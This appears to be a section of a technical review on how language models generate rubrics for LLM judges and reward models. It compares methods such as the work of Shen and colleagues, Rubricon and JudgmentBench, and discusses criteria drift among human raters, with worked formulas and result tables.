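GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B are far behind the best models of late 2026, so it matters whether better models write better criteria. The evidence is indirect because researchers usually change the model that writes the criteria and the model that judges with them at the same time. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which infers general criteria from preference data, Qwen3-235B scored 86.46% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-8B scored 80.91%. The larger model has almost 30 times as many parameters, but better judging could account for its entire 5.6-point lead.

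The model that writes the criteria does seem to need a minimum size. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer often failed to write criteria in the required format. They used the 14-billion-parameter version instead, but its criteria for health questions still had little in common with those that doctors wrote. Showing it doctors' rubrics for 20 similar questions helped a lot, though only teams that can find expert rubrics for a related task can do this.

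Developers can also train the writer and the judge to suit each other. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this using human preferences between responses. The pair may work well together, but a team that replaces the judge has the same problem again.

### Criteria that lower accuracy

Most studies of generated rubrics use yes/no questions instead of AutoMetrics' scale from 1 to 5. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these questions "atomic" criteria. They are easy to apply, but a question that both responses pass doesn't help choose between them.

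Bad criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write criteria after reading only the user's request. With these criteria, its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of responses, and from 67.1% to 55.2% on 10,200 human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. *C2* reports similar harm to reward models.

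Shen and colleagues identify three causes: criteria that are too general to separate the responses, criteria that favour the worse one, and criteria that repeat each other. Their theory gives each criterion k an edge μ_k, the amount by which it favours the better response more often than the worse one. If the weights are w_k, the probability of choosing the wrong response is at most

e^(−Ξ/2), where Ξ = (w₁μ₁ + … + w_mμ_m)² / (variance of the weighted sum of errors)

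General criteria add almost nothing to the numerator, misaligned criteria reduce it, and repetition increases the denominator. With m equally weighted criteria that have the same edge μ, error variance σ² and correlation ρ between their errors, this becomes

Ξ = (μ²/σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose each criterion favours the better response 65% of the time, so μ = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 and σ² = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the total error is roughly normally distributed, the accuracy is the normal probability below √Ξ:

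| Criteria | Correlation between errors | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 80% |
| 20 | 0 | 92% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 7, of which 2 favour the worse response | 0 | 64% |

Adding criteria hardly helps if they have the same errors, as with overlapping metrics. Having two misaligned criteria out of seven is about as harmful as heavy overlap.

This doesn't fully explain an accuracy below 50%. Misaligned criteria could cause it, but so could ties. Two responses that pass the same questions get the same score, and accuracy drops if a tie counts as an error.

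### Splitting, filtering and weighting

Shen and colleagues propose a remedy that starts by showing the model that writes the criteria eight sample responses along with the request. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. The program discards criteria that overlap with others and those that favour responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those from GPT-4o. The program stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria grew from 7.4 to about 20.

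The last step reduces the weight of criteria that tend to give the same verdict. The weights are Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores. They need no human ratings, because Σ depends only on the scores. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, and two correlate at 0.9 while the third is uncorrelated with both, the first two get a weight of 0.73 each and the third gets 1. The correlated pair then counts 1.45 times as much as the third, instead of twice as much. One-component PLS, which AutoMetrics uses, does not correct for this overlap.

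| Criteria used by GPT-4o | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Sample responses made the biggest difference on both sets. On human preferences, however, GPT-4o still did better without criteria than with them until the program split and filtered the criteria. The full method then beat GPT-4o without criteria by 6.6 points.

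The larger gain on JudgeBench is harder to interpret. The benchmark pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, so it doesn't measure preference. Both answers in each pair came from GPT-4o, while half of the sample responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, so some criteria may have contained Gemini's answer. Accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to better and more varied samples, which could also explain it.

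The filter also has a weakness, because it treats whatever the stronger model does more often as better. If travellers preferred short plans and the stronger model wrote long ones, the filter would throw out a good criterion about length. AutoMetrics avoids this by giving the writer examples of outputs that people rated high and low.

### Rubricon's refinements

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use the same comparison of strong and weak models and add a search for missing criteria. For each request, GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics. The program gives every criterion an edge, defined as

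edge = share of strong-model responses that pass − share of weak-model responses that pass

If four of five strong responses pass a criterion and one of three weak ones does, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The program keeps the rubric with the highest average edge, then adds criteria in four steps. First, it takes criteria from the discarded rubrics. Second, it checks that every requirement in the request has a criterion. Third, the model writes a deliberately bad response that the current rubric might miss, and a reviewer looks for its defects. Fourth, the model writes a response that satisfies every criterion, and the reviewer looks for what is still missing. The program then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could pass.

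Tkachenko and colleagues had generated rubrics and experts' rubrics rank responses from eight other models, some of them newer than GPT-5.1, and measured the Spearman correlation between the rankings on four benchmarks:

| Stage | Average correlation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After borrowing and checking the request | 0.362 | 24.6 |
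| After the deliberately bad response | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After the response that passes everything | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing bad criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | – |

Picking the best draft and borrowing from the others barely helped. Most of the gain came from testing the rubric on responses written to expose its gaps, removing bad criteria, and repeating the process. Shen and colleagues' method reached 0.393 with the same model.

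Better agreement with experts' rubrics didn't clearly lead to better predictions of human preference. On RubricBench, the set of misleading pairs described earlier, Rubricon chose correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the method of Shen and colleagues and 59.3% for a coding agent that was free to build rubrics in any way. The standard errors are nearly two points, so these results are indistinguishable. They also exclude pairs on which a rubric gave the two responses similar scores, which probably raises all three. GPT-5.1 is much newer than GPT-4o, but even a stronger rubric writer and a more careful procedure together left a large gap to the experts' rubrics, which gave accuracies above 80% with most judges.

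### Raters change their criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people need criteria to grade outputs but also change those criteria as they grade. All of the methods above assume a fixed standard. The finding came from a study of EvalGen, a tool they built in which people grade outputs while a language model proposes criteria based on the grades. (The product descriptions in AutoMetrics come from this work.) They call the change "criteria drift" and compare it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme after seeing what students get wrong.

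If people think of some criteria only after they see a particular failure, nobody can write a complete set beforehand. The problem returns whenever the outputs change. For example, if the travel team switches to a new model that invents hotel names, the old criteria may not cover this, because nobody had reason to complain about invented names in the earlier plans.

Drift also makes the ratings a weaker test of a criterion. Suppose a user rating 37 plans starts to check opening hours halfway through. A criterion about opening hours might have a correlation of 0 with the first half of the ratings and 0.4 with the second, or about 0.2 overall. That is hard to distinguish from chance, because with 37 ratings the correlation of an unrelated metric has a standard deviation of 0.17. Shankar and colleagues suggest asking users to regrade earlier outputs after revising their criteria. They also saw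 inconsistent grading and suggest majority votes as a possible remedy.

Other researchers have seen people revise criteria in the same way. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 people experienced in evaluating models refined their criteria as they used an LLM judge. Some added detailed rules, while others kept to general guidelines. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that experts, lay users and a language model set before and after seeing outputs. Some of the concerns people raised became less common after they saw outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. The researchers therefore ask how much of the change is real learning and how much is overfitting to the outputs people happened to see.

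Criteria written after seeing outputs are more relevant, but they can be too narrow if the set of outputs is small. This may also be a problem for AutoMetrics, whose rubric for travel plans mentions a monkey park.

A newer tool, Attune, derives its criteria from outputs that users have scored. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), by Attune's developers, argues that the tool must also work out what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores, then turn this into rules that cover every case. This addresses gaps in the initial criteria, but users still have to score new outputs when the system changes.

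### Scoring by criteria or comparing directly

Some qualities may be hard to put into criteria. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed evaluation methods in 3,334 papers.) For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions at each of three levels, prompting it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis.

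For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric that legal experts had written or compared the same kind of documents in pairs. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order:

| Measure | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation per task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
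| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap in the first row is so large partly because that row pools many judgments, about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. The second row, where the advantage is 12.7 points, is more relevant to a team that judges each output once.

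The intended order can also differ from human preference, because it records what each prompt asked for. A document from the "good" prompt can turn out better than one from the "excellent" prompt, and a lawyer who preferred it would be marked wrong. When GPT-5.4 compared documents from these two levels, it preferred the "excellent" one only 69 times out of 100. Yang and colleagues chose this definition of quality because using either lawyers' preferences or rubric scores as the standard would have favoured one of the methods.

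Length is a bigger concern, because documents from the higher levels were longer. The researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer, and they estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance in direct comparisons is associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, accuracy after removing it would be about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics, which they did not adjust for length. Longer legal documents may be better because they can cover more exceptions, so this adjustment could remove some real differences in quality.

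Documents from different levels earned the same number of points on about three quarters of the rubrics' individual criteria. Dhole and Agichtein also saw many ties when LLM judges applied general criteria to health advice, and fewer when the criteria were written for the specific question. But the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* were already specific to each task, so they may instead have produced ties because they measured things other than the six qualities in the prompt.

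Direct comparison also worked better than rubric scoring for all eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges. With GPT-5.4, part of the problem was the penalties in the rubrics, because better documents earned more points but also lost more. Removing the penalties made GPT-5.4's scores rank the documents much more accurately, but it made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

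Nobody has run this test with generated criteria. Comparing plans directly also doesn't give the travel team a score for each plan. Comparing every pair of the 37 training plans would take 666 calls to a judge, about as many as the 629 needed to score them on 17 generated metrics. But each new plan would require another 37 comparisons, whereas AutoMetrics' final score uses at most five metrics.
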